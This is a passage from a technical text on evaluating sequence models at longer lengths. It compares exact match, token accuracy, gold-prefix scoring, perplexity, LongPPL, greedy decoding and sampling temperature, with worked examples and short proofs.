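| Pair swapping, LSTM with queue | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The copying model's coarse accuracy fell almost to zero. Its fine accuracy fell by about half, because the model got through half of an average sequence before its first mistake. In reversal, the first mistake came much earlier, so both scores collapsed.

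In the last row, fine accuracy rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on the longer sequences, although the model got no better at the task. Grefenstette and colleagues found that the errors in pair swapping were consistent with a failure on the last two symbols, probably because the models kept trying to swap a pair when they should have stopped. Such a mistake affects three tokens, counting the end token, which is 9% of a 32-symbol sequence but only 3% of a 96-symbol one. The same mistake therefore lowers fine accuracy less as sequences grow.

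### How much of a collapse is arithmetic

Exact match falls with length even if a model is equally reliable at every token. If each token is correct with probability q, independently of the others, then for an output of n tokens

exact match = q^n

token accuracy = q

share before first error = (q + q² + … + q^n) / n

With q = 0.99, this gives:

| Output length | Exact match | Token accuracy | Share before first error |
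|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

Nothing about the model changes between 50 and 500 tokens, but a reader who saw only the first column of scores would conclude that it breaks down somewhere in that range.

The same formula can be used to check whether a drop in exact match comes only from small errors accumulating over more tokens. If exact match is s at length n and reliability per token stays constant, exact match at length m should be about s^(m/n). The copying LSTM scored 0.98 on targets that averaged 37 tokens, so at constant reliability it would have scored about 0.95 on the longer targets, which averaged about 97. It scored 0.01, so almost all of the drop came from the model copying each token less reliably.

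The check is rough because real errors are not independent. With 100-token outputs and 99% token accuracy, exact match can be anywhere from 0%, if every output contains one mistake, to 99%, if 1% of outputs are entirely wrong and the rest are entirely right. Neither score can replace the other, and researchers who save the outputs can calculate both without running the model again.

### Gold prefixes and free-running generation

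So far the model has generated its answer from its own earlier output. Many papers instead give the model a gold prefix, the correct answer up to each point, and score only its next token. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, define both kinds of error. For an input X and a correct output Z of T′ tokens, the gold-prefix error is the share of positions t at which

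f(X, first t tokens of Z) ≠ the next token of Z

where f is the model's choice of next token. Their end-to-end error lets the model generate all T′ tokens by itself and checks only the last one, which holds the final answer after any written working.

The two can differ widely on tasks where each token depends on the one before. In running parity, for example, the model reads a sequence of bits and, after each one, writes 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the model has learned the rule but makes an error at the fourth step.

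| | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Input bits | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 |
| Correct output | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Output with gold prefixes | 1 1 0 **0** 1 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Free-running output | 1 1 0 **0 0 1 1 1 0 1** |

With gold prefixes, the test replaces the wrong fourth token before the model makes its fifth prediction, and token accuracy is 90%. In free-running generation the model applies the rule correctly to a wrong total. Every later token is wrong, including the final answer, and token accuracy is 30%. Gold-prefix scoring therefore measures how often the model makes a new mistake, and leaves out the damage each mistake does afterwards. (Under greedy decoding, exact match is the same either way, for a reason that the next section explains.)

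Gold prefixes can also give away part of the answer. If a model writes a sum starting from the last digit, the correct digit in one column reveals whether a carry came into that column, which lets the model work out the carry into the next, so it never has to get a long chain of carries right by itself. A low gold-prefix score, such as those that *Recurrent Looped Transformer* reports at 32 digits, is therefore strong evidence against a model.

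A model can score well above zero on gold-prefix token accuracy without the ability being tested. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 factual questions to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and had another model judge whether its answers agreed with the reference answers. On the 67% of questions where the answers disagreed, gold-prefix token accuracy was still 37.6%, while whole-answer accuracy was 0.0%. Token accuracy was only slightly higher, at 40.6%, on the questions where the answers were judged to agree. Liu and colleagues explain that after the word "Massachusetts" a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Written working is predictable in the same way, because much of it consists of fixed phrases and separators, but random digits are not.

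Training normally uses gold prefixes too. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, points out that this follows from ordinary probability, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the true tokens before it. In use, however, the model continues from its own output. Critics call this mismatch exposure bias, since the model never learns to continue from its own mistakes. Schmidt argues that the underlying problem is generalisation. On either view, prefixes that contain errors are the inputs most likely to be unfamiliar to the model, and a gold-prefix test includes none of them.

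### Perplexity

Ordinary text has no single correct continuation, so exact match is of little use there. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability that the model gives to each token of the real text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}) )

Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token and the logarithm is natural. A model that gives every correct token probability 1/k has perplexity k, and the lowest possible value is 1. The standard calculation conditions each prediction on the correct preceding tokens and involves no decoding, so it measures the model's probabilities, not the text it would write.

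Perplexity can be lower, and so better, for a model that makes a copying mistake than for one that copies perfectly. In the ten-token example, suppose a model gives the correct token probability 0.99 everywhere except at the fourth position, where the correct "4" gets 0.4 and "6" gets 0.6. Greedy decoding picks "6", so the copy is wrong, but the perplexity is only 1.11. A second model that gives every correct token 0.6 copies all ten tokens correctly, yet its perplexity is 1.67. If the first model made the same single mistake in a 100-token copy, its perplexity would be 1.02, compared with 1.01 without the mistake.

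Perplexity is a popular test of long contexts because it can be measured on any long document. Researchers plot it against the amount of text the model has read, and treat a flat or falling curve as a sign that the model handles the longer context. A flat curve does show that the model's predictions haven't broken down, unlike those of the transformer with sinusoidal position embeddings that Press and colleagues tested. But the model may still be ignoring the distant text, since nearby words are enough to predict most tokens.

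The share of tokens that need distant text can be very small. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) examined 10,000 passages from government reports, nearly all of them 32,768 tokens long. Only 1.42% of the tokens were easy to predict with the full context and much harder with the nearest 4,096 tokens. Suppose a model lost all access to distant text, and the log-probability of each of these tokens fell by 2. Its perplexity on those tokens would rise 7.4-fold, but its overall log-perplexity would rise by only 0.0142 × 2 = 0.028. That would take a perplexity of 8.00 to 8.23, and the curve would still look flat on most charts.

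*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, an open model with a context window of only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer contexts. Across the long-context models, perplexity also did not correspond to performance on most question-answering and summarising tasks.

However, distant text does seem to help models predict many tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measured three long-context models as the context grew from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost every setting, each doubling of the context improved the prediction of more than 40% of the tokens, and more tokens improved than got worse. Perplexity that keeps falling as the context grows is therefore some evidence that a model is using distant text, but perplexity that only stays flat is not.

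A 2026 claim of length extrapolation shows how much depends on the measure. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, introduced the state-space model that Fujii and Yamakita later modified. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on passages of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on held-out web text at longer context lengths. From this they concluded that Mamba-3 "exhibits strong length extrapolation", while its predecessor Mamba-2 falters. They also gave the same models retrieval tests with one planted item to find. In one version, accuracy changed as follows when the text grew from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens:

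| Model | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Mamba-3 did better than Mamba-2 on both measures, so perplexity was informative. But a model that still predicts web text well far beyond its training window lost almost half of its retrieval accuracy at twice that window. The claim holds for next-token prediction on web text but not for remembering a particular fact. Lahoti and colleagues themselves describe retrieval as a natural weakness of models with a fixed-size state.

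### A wrong copy with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this kind of failure in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their task is to copy a string of bits. For example, after 01010 and a stop symbol, the model must write 01010. The theorem applies to transformers that generate text left to right and use any common positional encoding, including rotary. It relies on an earlier continuity result for such transformers. If two inputs have the same length, end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, the model gives almost the same next-token probabilities for both.

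The argument starts by assuming that the model can copy the first N bits of an infinite string α for every N, always giving the correct bit a probability clearly above one half.

1. Flip one bit in the first N bits of α, and call the new string β. The two strings differ in a fraction 1/N of their bits, which becomes as small as one likes when N grows.
2. By continuity, once N is large enough, the model's probabilities on β are so close to those on α that each bit of α still has a probability above one half.
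3. Greedy decoding therefore outputs α when the input is β. The copy is wrong at the flipped bit.
4. The log-perplexity of the correct answer β has one bad term, at the flipped bit. That term cannot exceed a fixed limit, because the numerical precision of the computation keeps probabilities above some tiny minimum. Divided by N, it shrinks towards zero, and the other terms are almost the same as for α.

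So the two log-perplexities converge as the strings get longer, although the model copies one string perfectly and the other wrongly. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings tends to zero, the best possible value. For example, if the model gives every bit of α probability 0.99, the flipped bit of β gets 0.01. The log-perplexity of α is then 0.010 at any length, while that of β is 0.056 at 100 bits and 0.0105 at 10,000 bits. Exact match for β is 0 at both lengths.

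Veličković and colleagues calculate log-perplexity along the model's own greedy output rather than a gold prefix. This makes little difference here, since the two prefixes differ in at most one bit and the same averaging would hide the effect. They also discuss sampling, where the outcome depends on how the error rate compares with the length. More importantly, the theorem doesn't say how large N has to be, so a real model might copy every string correctly up to lengths greater than anyone uses.

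They tested this with a string of zeros as α and the same string ending in a 1 as β. They used a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google with four billion parameters, which they prompted to copy. In both models, the probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of correctly writing the final 1 collapsed. The log-perplexities of the two strings also moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. The effect therefore appears at practical lengths, at least in a model of this size and on strings this repetitive.

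### Choosing a checkpoint by perplexity

Averaging is only part of the trouble. Veličković and colleagues also considered a task with a single yes-or-no output, where there are no other tokens to average over. If a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer probability c, its log-perplexity is

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The second term becomes very large when c is close to 1, so confident mistakes are expensive. Three models show the effect:

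| Accuracy | Confidence c | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.699 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Choosing by perplexity would mean picking the 70% model over the 85% one. The 85% model even has slightly worse perplexity than a model that always gives both answers equal probability. Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls, if an accurate model with low confidence becomes more confident. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a log-perplexity of 0.551. If its confidence rose to 0.8, its perplexity would improve even if its accuracy fell to 77%.

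At the training lengths, accuracy and confidence tend to rise together, so perplexity is usually a good guide to accuracy. Veličković and colleagues tested whether this holds on longer inputs by training a transformer to compute the parity of strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each one on new strings of the training lengths and on strings of 128 bits. At the training lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy across checkpoints was −0.94. (They measured accuracy as micro-F1, which equals ordinary accuracy when each item has one answer.) At 128 bits the correlation was positive, meaning that checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint at that length had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

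Someone who chose a checkpoint by its perplexity on the long strings would thus probably have picked a poor one. This result covers only one task and one kind of model. Transformers often score close to chance on parity beyond their training lengths, as in the tests by Ebrahimi and colleagues, and the ranking of checkpoints that close to chance depends largely on luck. The loss of the strong correlation is therefore better evidence than which checkpoint ranked first.

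Perplexity at the training lengths is not a reliable guide either. Grefenstette and colleagues chose their best models by average training perplexity, and report that in most cases this did not pick the model that performed best.

### LongPPL and the case against averaging

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, had earlier considered two explanations for the poor match between perplexity and long-context performance. Either log-probability is a flawed measure, or the average includes too many tokens that don't test the use of long contexts. They favoured the second and proposed LongPPL, which calculates perplexity only on tokens that are hard to predict without distant text.

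A reference model picks these tokens. It predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only the nearest part. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), which uses a short context of about 4,096 tokens, keeps a token if it meets two conditions:

log p_long − log p_short > 2

log p_long > −2

The first condition requires that the full context make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second excludes tokens that the reference model gives a probability below 13.5% even with the full context, because failing to predict them would be weak evidence about memory. The score is the exponential of the average −log p over the remaining tokens, where p is the probability given by the model under test. In 50 government reports, 3,920 tokens met both conditions, and one report had none.

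In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with six hybrids, in which every second layer either used attention limited to nearby tokens or carried a recurrent state. The curves for average loss on ordinary text, which is log-perplexity, almost coincided for all seven models. Their LongPPL scores differed clearly early in training, with the hybrid whose local attention covered 2,048 tokens well behind, but the gaps closed as training continued. Qiao and colleagues also limited the full-attention layers of trained hybrids to about 2,048 tokens, and LongPPL rose sharply, which is good evidence that it measures the use of distant text.

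The tokens LongPPL selects depend on the reference model's abilities, and the measure is of little use when the text has no distant context. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on short written reasoning with Gemma 3 4B, to predict which styles of reasoning work best. Its rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, depending on the setting, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

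Veličković and colleagues accept that averaging causes much of the problem, and expect it to affect LongPPL less because LongPPL averages over fewer tokens. Whether it does depends on the task. If a model copies random symbols from a large alphabet and the original lies outside the short context, nearly every output token depends on distant text. LongPPL would then select nearly all of them, and a single mistake would still barely change the average. LongPPL also doesn't remove the penalty for confident mistakes, which affects even one-token answers. Both explanations that Fang and colleagues considered seem partly right. Where a task has a known correct answer, exact match avoids both the averaging and the penalty.

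### Scores relative to short-length accuracy

Some comparisons divide a model's accuracy on long inputs by its accuracy on short ones to separate the effect of length from general ability, and this sometimes works well. In the retrieval results above, Mamba-2 was less accurate than Mamba-3 on short inputs and also more sensitive to length, keeping only 22% of its short-input accuracy while Mamba-3 kept 53%.

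The ratio does not show how accurate a model was on the shorter sequences. In the experiments of Grefenstette and colleagues, the LSTM with a queue had a ratio of 1.00 on both copying and pair swapping. It scored 1.00 on copying in both ranges of length but only 0.55 on pair swapping, where it failed on nearly half of the sequences in each range. Ranking models by ratio can also place a less accurate model first. A model that falls from 50% to 45% has a ratio of 0.90, and one that falls from 100% to 80% has a ratio of 0.80, although the second is far more accurate on long inputs.

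Guessing further distorts the ratio of accuracy on long sequences to accuracy on short ones. A model that has learned nothing about parity scores about 50% at every length, which gives a ratio of 1.00. A model that falls from 60% to 55% has a lower ratio, 0.92. If its accuracies are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, they become 0.20 and 0.10, and the ratio drops to 0.50. The ratio also depends on the score used. Between 10 and 100 tokens, the imaginary model with 99% reliability per token has a ratio of 1.00 on token accuracy and 0.40 on exact match.

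When short-length accuracy is very low, the ratio is mostly noise. Suppose a model scores 2% on 1,000 short items and 2% on 1,000 long ones. Each score has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, more than a fifth of the score itself, so a rough 95% interval for the ratio of 1.00 runs from about 0.4 to 1.6.

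## What greedy decoding measures

Every score in the last section except perplexity requires the model to generate an output, and most length tests on tasks with one right answer use greedy decoding to do this. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so wrong answers can't be due to unlucky sampling, and in principle one run per item is enough. An item counts as correct only if the model ranks the correct token first at every step, including the end token.

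### Exact match with and without gold prefixes

Under greedy decoding, a test can compute exact match without generating anything. Let f be the rule that takes the text so far and returns the highest-scoring token. If two tokens tie, f must always pick the same one, and both Yang and colleagues and Veličković and colleagues build such a tie-breaking rule into their definitions. Let x be the input and y_1 … y_n its only correct answer, where y_n is the end token. The two kinds of test then produce these tokens at step t:

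free-running: o_t = f(x, o_1 … o_{t−1})

gold prefix: g_t = f(x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

The free-running output is entirely correct exactly when every gold-prefix prediction is correct. The proof is by induction on t.

1. Suppose that every gold-prefix prediction is correct. At the first step there is no prefix yet, so o_1 = f(x) = g_1 = y_1.
2. Suppose that the first t − 1 free-running tokens are correct. The model then has the same input in both tests, so o_t = g_t = y_t. All n tokens are therefore correct, and the output stops at y_n.
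3. Now suppose instead that the free-running output is correct. Before each step, the model's own output is the same as the gold prefix, so g_t = o_t = y_t.

By the same argument, the first mistake comes at the same position in both tests, so the share of tokens before it is also equal. Testing with gold prefixes saves a lot of time with transformers, which can process all the prefixes of a 1,000-token answer in one parallel pass, while free-running generation takes 1,000 sequential passes.

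The equality doesn't extend to token accuracy, as the running-parity example showed. It also fails when a task has several acceptable answers. If the task is to list the prime factors of 15 in any order and the reference answer is "3 5", a model that writes "5 3" passes a free-running test with a checker that accepts either order, but its first token is wrong under gold prefixes. A similar problem arises when the model writes out its working but only the final answer counts. A model that misapplies the parity rule at two steps still gets the right answer, because the second error cancels the first.

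Some gold-prefix tests leave out the end token. A model that copies 7 2 9 correctly and then adds a 4 passes such a test but fails in free-running generation. For their copying theorem, Veličković and colleagues define greedy decoding as a choice between only 0 and 1, so the definition covers what the model copies but not when it stops.

Finally, the proof assumes that f is the same function in both tests. In free-running generation, the program stores its results for earlier tokens and computes one new position at a time, while a gold-prefix pass computes many positions together. These calculations are mathematically equivalent but may round differently. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a program that computes attention sums in blocks of 32 positions and handles stored and new positions separately. It needs five blocks for 80 stored positions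 and 48 new ones, but four if all 128 are processed together. The sums can then differ in their last digits, which is enough to swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

### Confidence makes no difference to the score

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, however small its lead. One model might give the correct token a probability of 51% and its only rival 49%, a logit gap of 0.04, while another gives them 99.9% and 0.1%, a gap of 6.9. If these probabilities held at every token of a 20-token answer, both models would score a perfect exact match under greedy decoding. Sampling at T = 1 would reproduce the first model's answer about once in 700,000 attempts and the second model's 98% of the time.

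A model's confidence can therefore fall steadily with length while its greedy accuracy stays at 100%. Suppose the margin at the hardest step is 5 at length 10, 3 at length 20, 1 at length 30 and −1 at length 40. Greedy accuracy is 100% at the first three lengths and zero at length 40, even though the model gets worse throughout.

Sudden drops like this are common in practice. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had 205 models count identical items in sequences of growing length, and scored each reply as right or wrong. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the best was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths only a tenth as long as the model's capacity. Right-or-wrong scores can't show whether the models' confidence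 had been falling before the drop.

Discarding the margin also affects the error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly at T = 1 varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1. The expected score is 50% either way, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 percentage points for either greedy decoding or one sample per question, and 2.9 points for a very large number of samples per question. So greedy decoding removes the randomness of the draws but makes the score no more precise than one sample per question does, and repeating the run can't reduce the standard error.

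Rounding can also change the average score. If the chances of a correct answer vary evenly from 1/3 to 1 across test items, sampling gives an expected score of 67% and greedy decoding gives 75%. The loss of precision matters less when a program can generate unlimited test items, because a designer can use the same computing time to test new items instead of sampling repeatedly.

### The greedy answer may not be the most probable one

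Taking the top token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model is adding 38 and 44, writes the tens digit first, and is unsure about the carry. It gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4. After the mistaken "7" it is uncertain how to continue, but after "8" it is fairly sure. Leaving out the end token, the possible answers are:

| Answer | First digit | Second digit | Whole answer |
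|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 71 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 73 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| **82** | 0.4 | 0.9 | **0.36** |
| 83 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding writes 72 and scores zero, although the correct answer, 82, is the most probable of the five. Beam search, described in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers at each step and extends all of them. With two partial answers, it keeps both "7" and "8" and then finds 82. For longer answers, beam search is an approximation, because checking all 10^20 strings of 20 digits is infeasible.

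The greedy answer can differ from the most probable answer only when its total probability is one half or less. Above one half, all the other answers together have less probability than the greedy one. The difference hardly ever matters at the training lengths, where a well-trained model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. It matters more on longer sequences, where the probabilities tend to be more spread out.

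### One output out of many

In the sum above, a user who samples at T = 1 sees the right answer 36% of the time, while a greedy test records a complete failure. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured how common such cases are. The study took four models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters and drew about 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. At a temperature of 0, the chance of success can only be 0 or 1. As the temperature rose, the chance of success on nearly all questions either started at 1 and fell, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. Many of the questions that started at 0 peaked at a temperature just above 0. These were typically easy questions, and a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong greedy answer.

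Greedy decoding can also reach the right answer where most samples fail. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a school mathematics problem that Qwen2-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered correctly with greedy decoding but got wrong in 89% of 128 samples. A boy's parents have paid $60 for 10 karate classes, and he may miss some as long as the cost per class he attends stays at or below $10. The answer is 4, because $60 covers six classes at $10 each. With greedy decoding, the model calculated that each class costs $6 and subtracted 6 from 10, which also gives 4. The reasoning is wrong and the answer is right by luck, though Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding. A single correct greedy output doesn't show that the model can solve the problem reliably.

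### Why temperature 0 does not always repeat

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs on repeated runs, though in theory it should give the same one every time. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A token's score comes from very long sums, so adding in a different order can change the score's last digits. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, that change may affect which one is chosen.

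Researchers disagree somewhat about why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how the graphics processor schedules parallel operations. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. On a shared server, the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changes with how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. The batch size determines how the program splits up each sum.

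The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the 103rd, 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these versions took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same method into SGLang, a program for running language models.

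Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware, batch size and number format affect benchmark scores under greedy decoding. They ran four models on 12 setups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They also compared BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, with FP32, a 32-bit format that stores 23. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's outputs diverged across setups on over 90% of problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32.

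Most of these differences had little effect on the final answers. In BF16, the standard deviation of the model's MATH500 accuracy across the 12 setups was only 1.04 percentage points. On AIME'24, a mathematics competition with just 30 problems, it was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 spread is less than three problems, but it would be enough to reverse many published comparisons.

One example shows how close the top two tokens can be. These are their probabilities at the point where two BF16 runs on the same question diverged:

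| Next token | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

In run A, the two scores differ by about 0.125, which is the spacing between adjacent BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. A one-step change in rounding can therefore make the scores equal.

Longer outputs give rounding more chances to change a token, just as they give the model more chances to make an error. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a near-tie that rounding flips, two runs have a 1% chance of diverging within 10 tokens, 63% within 1,000 and almost 100% within 10,000. After the first difference, each run continues from different text, so the outputs often stay different. This probably helps explain why reasoning models, which write long solutions before they answer, varied more than the others. The standard deviation of output length on AIME'24 was over 9,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter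 reasoning model and 211 for an ordinary model of the same size.

In a length test with one right answer, rounding can change the score only where the correct token and the most likely wrong token are nearly tied. Near-ties should be rare within the training window and more common at lengths where the model is starting to fail. Long sequences also take more memory, so a researcher may have to run them in smaller batches, which makes batch size vary with length. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for single greedy runs, although it doubles the memory and time. For small models trained from scratch, the extra memory and time are usually manageable.

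Software can change the result of a greedy test for reasons other than rounding. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters through five programs with greedy decoding in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*. Compared with the reference program, two programs shifted Llama-3.2-1B's average score by about 5 points out of 100, and the other two hardly changed it. One of the large shifts came from how the program handled the prompt, even though the weights were identical. A report of a greedy test should therefore name the program and its version, the number format and the batch size.

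### Greedy decoding and sampling on ordinary benchmarks

Song and colleagues made the best-known comparison of greedy decoding and sampling in 2024. They tested models of that time on seven benchmarks, with greedy decoding and with up to 128 samples per question at T = 1. Greedy decoding scored higher on most of the benchmarks, and the largest gaps were in programming. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

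| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 35.7 |

The decoding method can change which model looks better. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B was 10 points ahead of Yi-1.5-6B with greedy decoding and 4 points behind with sampling. Most models did slightly better with sampling on AlpacaEval, which consists of fairly simple open-ended requests. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods' scores were usually within 3 points of each other.

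Later results suggest the size of the gap depends on the model and the temperature. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models on writing code for 3D objects. The two stronger models had indistinguishable scores at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, on turning tree-structured expressions into text and back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% with greedy decoding to 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0.

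In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested 13 open models on 50 difficult multiple-choice questions that required written reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. More of the six models' outputs hit the output limit or never stated an answer, while wrong answers did not become more common. For three of the six, the outputs that did finish at 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions. A large gap between greedy and sampled scores can therefore come from outputs that fail to give an answer rather than from more wrong answers.

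### Choosing what to measure

The case for greedy decoding is that it measures what the model has learned, without randomness from a temperature the user chose. In a test of whether a model learned to add, sampling a digit other than the most probable one only adds noise. Masoudian and colleagues also recommend deterministic decoding for comparing programs, because any remaining difference then comes from the software.

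The argument against greedy decoding is that few people use models this way. La Rosa found that default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding is now less common. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, and recommends sampling several answers per question or, for one-token answers, using the model's probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further, arguing that evaluations should describe the whole distribution of a model's outputs. Greedy decoding also isn't always available. Nine of the ten models that Dai and Fan tested repeatedly to check their results had no temperature control.

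Miller makes an exception for tests meant to study the model at the new temperature, and most length tests on small models fall under it. Nobody uses a 25-million-parameter addition model as a product, so there are no usual settings to imitate, and researchers want to know whether the model ranks the correct digit first. But a claim that a deployed assistant can handle long inputs should be based on several samples per item, generated at the settings its users have.

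For tasks with one right answer, a researcher with access to the model's scores can use the same gold-prefix pass to measure greedy exact match, the probability of every correct token, and its margin over the highest-scoring wrong token. Reporting the smallest margin in each answer, averaged at each length, would show whether a model with perfect accuracy is close to failing.

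## How temperature interacts with length

A sampled answer is a series of random draws, and exact match requires every draw to produce the correct token. Longer answers need more draws, so a temperature that causes errors in few 10-token answers can cause errors in most 1,000-token answers, even if the model assigns the correct token the same probability at every step.

### How small risks add up

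Suppose that, as long as the output so far is correct, the model gives the next correct token a probability of 1 − γ. Sampling gets the first token right with probability 1 − γ, the first two with probability (1 − γ)², and all N tokens, including the end token, with probability

P(all correct) = (1 − γ)^N

This is the earlier formula q^n with q = 1 − γ. It holds even if errors at different steps are not independent, because each token's probability is already conditional on the tokens before it. The only assumption is that γ is the same at every step.

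Boole's inequality gives a quick estimate that also works when γ varies. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so

P(at least one error) ≤ γ_1 + γ_2 + … + γ_N

which is Nγ if every step is equally risky. For γ = 0.0001 and N = 100, the bound is 1% and the exact value is 0.995%. For γ = 0.01 and N = 100, the bound is a useless 100%, while the exact value is 63%. As Veličković and colleagues point out, sampling is unlikely to make any mistake in copying a string if Nγ is far below 1. A model that has to be reliable over 1,000 tokens therefore needs a γ far below 0.001.

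The temperature changes γ. For a choice between two tokens, Veličković and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

γ_T = γ^(1/T) / ((1 − γ)^(1/T) + γ^(1/T))

With γ = 0.01, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the correct token. A temperature of T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 they become 99², or 9,801 to 1, so the chance of an error falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The table shows the effect on exact match.

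| Temperature | Error per token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 98.6% | 86.9% | 24.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 63.3% | 1.0% | below 0.001% |

Every row describes the same model. Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 1 lowers the score by less than 10 points at 10 tokens and by 62 points at 100 tokens.

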